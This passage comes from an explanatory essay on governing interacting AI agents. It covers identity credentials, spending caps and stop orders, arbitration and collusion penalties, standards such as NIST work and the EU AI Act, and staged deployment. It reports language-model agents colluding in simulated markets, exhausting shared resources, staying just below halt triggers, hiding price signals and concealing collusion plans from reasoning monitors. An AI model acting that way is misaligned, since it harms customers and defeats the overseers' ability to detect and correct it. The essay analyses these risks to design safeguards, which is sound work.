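Some commercial systems already identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made the payment. This is practical because a payment network sets the terms, as in the federated tier, but it isn't evidence that identified agents behave any better.

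Technical standards for agent credentials exist in open environments, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security before Let's Encrypt, a service that provides free, automatic certificates and became nearly universal. Cancelling an agent's credential is also difficult when no central body can notify everyone. Credentials can instead be set to expire quickly, but this is awkward for agents that run for months.

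Reputation systems can fail even when agents' identities are reliable. An agent can build a good reputation by dealing honestly on small jobs, then cheat on a large one. Language models that pass on reports about other agents also tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that had solved either this bias or the problem of fake identities.

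Stronger identification also reduces privacy, since proving that each owner is a real and separate person usually takes official documents, a phone number or a bank card. Cryptography can limit what owners have to reveal, for example by letting them prove they have enough money for a purchase without showing their balance. A harder problem is that well-reviewed agents attract more customers and therefore more reviews, so a better newcomer may struggle to compete.

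### Limits and halts

Agents can do damage faster than people can investigate it, so some controls have to work automatically. A firm can cap what an agent spends, how many actions it takes and how many copies run at once. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic's service for running agents limits the number of agents in a session and how far they can delegate work to one another. A stop order must also reach any agents that the stopped agent has started, or they may keep running unsupervised. These controls must be in software that the agents can't change.

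Restricting an agent may be better than shutting it down. If claims rise twentyfold after a storm, an insurer that shut down its claims agent would leave people with damaged homes waiting for help. It could instead keep accepting claims but slow payments until staff had checked a sample. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework recommends similar steps, first slowing an agent's use of tools, then isolating sensitive resources, and finally shutting the agent down.

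Halting the agents also does not undo what they have already done. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. The insurer could restore its own records this way, but not a roof that a builder has removed.

Surges can also come from many agents reacting to the same news. Reid and colleagues imagine customers' agents that all switch to an insurer when it cuts its price, then all leave when the extra demand pushes the price up. They propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. A delay gives people time to respond, but if it is the same for everyone, the customers may arrive together later. Staggering the switches would work better. If each of 300,000 agents could switch only on one randomly chosen day in a 30-day month, at most about 10,000 would move on a typical day. But some customers would pay the old price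 for weeks, and insurers would have less reason to compete.

Limits are also useful when agents share a resource that can run out. In the GovSim simulations, described by Reid and colleagues, language models managed resources such as fish stocks and pasture. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A limit has to apply to everyone, because a firm that restrained only its own agent would leave more for the others to take. The simulations provide stronger evidence that such limits are needed than about which ones work.

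Trading halts have the longest record, and it is mixed. Prices steadied after a five-second pause in 2010, but halts made some funds harder to trade in 2015. Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a halt. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend secret triggers for limits on shared resources. But honest firms can't plan around a secret trigger or tell whether the operator applied it fairly. Letting an independent auditor see the trigger would help with fairness.

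No single operator in an open environment can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. An operator that tried might also interrupt other people's business, and Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what legal protection that operator would have.

### Disputes, penalties and liability

Suppose the builder has already taken off the old roof when the insurer discovers the confusion over "authorised". For cases like this, Reid and colleagues propose that the network's agreement name an arbitrator, say what counts as evidence, and allow time to cancel large commitments. Each firm would also sign its agent's records cryptographically. The signature would show that the firm vouched for the record and that nobody had changed it after signing, but not that the record was true.

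Records won't always show who was at fault. They may be incomplete, or so tangled that nobody can find the decisive step. Sometimes several reasonable actions cause the harm together, and no single step is decisive. The agreement therefore needs to specify in advance who bears such losses.

Splitting a loss equally is simple but can discourage care. If a $60 check would prevent a $100 loss, a builder that bears half of the loss would have to spend $60 to save $50, so it would skip the check, even though the check would leave the two firms $40 better off overall. Charging the whole loss to the firm that could have prevented it most cheaply would give that firm a reason to act, but the arbitrator would have to work out which firm that was.

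Contracts also do little for people outside them. If the builders' agents keep quotes high, the insurer may raise its premiums, and its customers have no claim under an agreement they never signed. Protecting those customers would take a regulator or a right to sue.

Arbitration and cancellation periods are familiar from ordinary commerce, but Reid and colleagues give no results from disputes between agents. The evidence on automatic penalties is better. Pierucci and colleagues tested them in a simulated market where two firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply, and more supply meant lower prices. Firms in such a market can collude by specialising, so that each has a product to itself.

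Suppose two firms each sell a product that costs nothing to make, and the price of each product is $100 minus the total number of units the two firms supply.

| | Units each firm supplies | Price of each product | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | About 33 of each | About $33 | About $2,222 |
| Each firm takes one product | 50 of its own | $50 | $2,500 |

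Dividing the market earns each firm about $278 more per round than competing. A larger fine would make competing more profitable if the firms always had to pay it. If the monitor detects only half of the rounds in which they divide the market, the fine has to exceed about $556.

In the experiment, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without added rules. A written ban in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. The researchers then published a list of forbidden conduct, with penalties and ways for a firm to return to good standing. Software looked for collusion in the public market results and applied the listed penalties, but it never changed a firm's decisions directly. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs (5 of 90).

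This is good evidence that enforced penalties can work where instructions fail, although the researchers were testing their own system. The setting was also favourable because there were only two firms, both had to accept the penalties, and the software had access to the results it needed. A repair network could come close to these conditions, but an open environment could not.

Penalties can also fall on firms that have not colluded. The researchers treated specialisation as one sign of collusion, but a builder may repair only roofs because that is the trade it knows. Before fining anyone, a network would need to consider innocent explanations, which takes time and human judgement.

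### Standards and laws

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026, and its contributors included AI developers, government institutes and academics. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. The sixth, multi-agent stability, covers failures that come from interactions between agents. Under it, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and firms that deploy agents should test them together even if each has passed its tests alone. Testing across deployments that share models or tools is a "shared responsibility", which may mean that nobody does it. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that this principle is among the most recent and that much of it still needs research.

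Standards bodies have started to treat interaction between agents as a subject of its own. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre asked for comments on the security of agents, with threats from multi-agent systems as a distinct topic. NIST plans further reports on that topic. A Chinese standards committee's list of threats includes errors that cascade between agents, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources. Australian and allied cybersecurity agencies also warn about cascading failures. These documents don't oblige any company to act, but they can give later rules a common vocabulary.

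The European Union's AI Act has binding rules that could help indirectly. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a high-risk system or interrupt it with a stop button. Article 15 requires measures against harmful feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If these articles covered the insurer's agent, a stop button would halt that agent but not the builders' agents. The rule on feedback loops concerns how a system's outputs affect its own later behaviour, and does not directly address how several owners' agents affect one another. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, and the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

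Under the White House accord, an auditor could ask how a company tests its agents in groups, but auditing one company can't show how its agents behave with another's. The New York and California laws on pricing software come closer to regulating interaction because they deal with what several parties' software does together, but they cover only rents and prices. None of these laws or accords requires two companies to test their agents together.

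### When safeguards conflict

Making agents harder to exploit may also make them treat others worse, as the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena suggest. Developers need to know whether they can train an agent to reject false claims without also training it to win by any means. They could measure both in the same agent by recording how much it loses to a dishonest seller and how much it overcharges customers when it meets a rival.

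Training agents to cooperate can also help them collude. Builders' agents that tell each other who has spare roof tiles can get houses repaired sooner, but they can keep prices high if they also share what they plan to quote. Their network could allow messages about stock and ban messages about prices. This would stop open agreements on prices, but agents could still hide price signals in stock figures or learn to follow each other's quotes.

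Having agents fill in forms instead of writing free text makes secret agreements harder and misunderstandings less common. But when Anthropic's agents had contradictory orders, they often settled the conflict by explaining their situation in their own words, which a form might have prevented. A form should at least let an agent report a conflict and ask for a person to help.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor that reads this text can detect a plan to collude. But if developers train a model to avoid setting off the monitor, it may learn to hide the plan instead of abandoning it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of training, which preserves the warning but gives up an obvious way to correct the behaviour.

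Agents that share information to work together may reveal too much. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models leaked private information in about 40% of meeting summaries, even when instructed to protect it. An insurer's agent that books a roof repair might reveal that a house will be empty in August. The insurer could give its agent a placeholder for the address and have separate software fill in the real one only for the chosen builder. But the builder still needs to know when work can start, and that date may reveal the absence.

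### Whether rules would be premature

Someone could find these safeguards useful and still think it too early to require them. In mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another. Most used agents internally, where staff or software could check the results, or gave outward-facing agents very narrow tasks. When several agents handled a query, often only one was active at a time. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers. The researchers spoke to a selection of firms and did not run a survey, but their account suggests that agents from different firms interact less often than adoption figures might imply.

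Detailed rules for such a young market could easily be wrong. A compulsory message format might suit today's models but hold back better ones, and a mandatory test might measure the wrong thing and give customers false confidence. Firms also learn from deployment, and rules that stopped agents from interacting would prevent some of that learning.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Reid and colleagues argue that identity systems, shared monitoring and halts across platforms are cheaper to build now and may be impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on other arrangements. This is a prediction, and it supports some measures more than others. A record of which agent did what will be useful whichever failures become common, whereas a fixed limit on how often agents may trade could prove unnecessary or harmful.

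The lack of accepted safeguards is already holding back some deployments. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often refuse to approve broad, autonomous agents because they can't list everything the agents might do. Casper and Mindermann also describe uncertainty about reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. Some firms might therefore deploy agents sooner if they had a clear standard to meet.

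Staged deployment is a middle position between writing detailed rules now and writing none until something goes wrong. Amazon Web Services recommends starting agents under mandatory human oversight and automatically reducing their autonomy after a security problem. The insurer could begin by having its agent recommend payments for staff to approve, then let it pay small claims without approval. If staff checked 3,000 of those small claims and found no serious errors, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below 0.1%, provided that errors were independent and future claims were similar.

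Both conditions may fail after a storm. The insurer would need to simulate a surge before relying on its record from ordinary days. It could then test its agent with builders' agents in an isolated environment. After that, it could move on to small repairs that either side can cancel, and raise the limit as the records improve.

Even if each firm in the network passed through these stages carefully, the number of agents and the damage they could do together could keep growing. The network's operator could prevent this by capping the total value of the jobs that agents agree to each day, and raising the cap only when the whole group has performed well. Customers who run their own agents don't need anyone's approval to move to the next stage, so the insurer can only decide how much its website will let an unidentified agent do.
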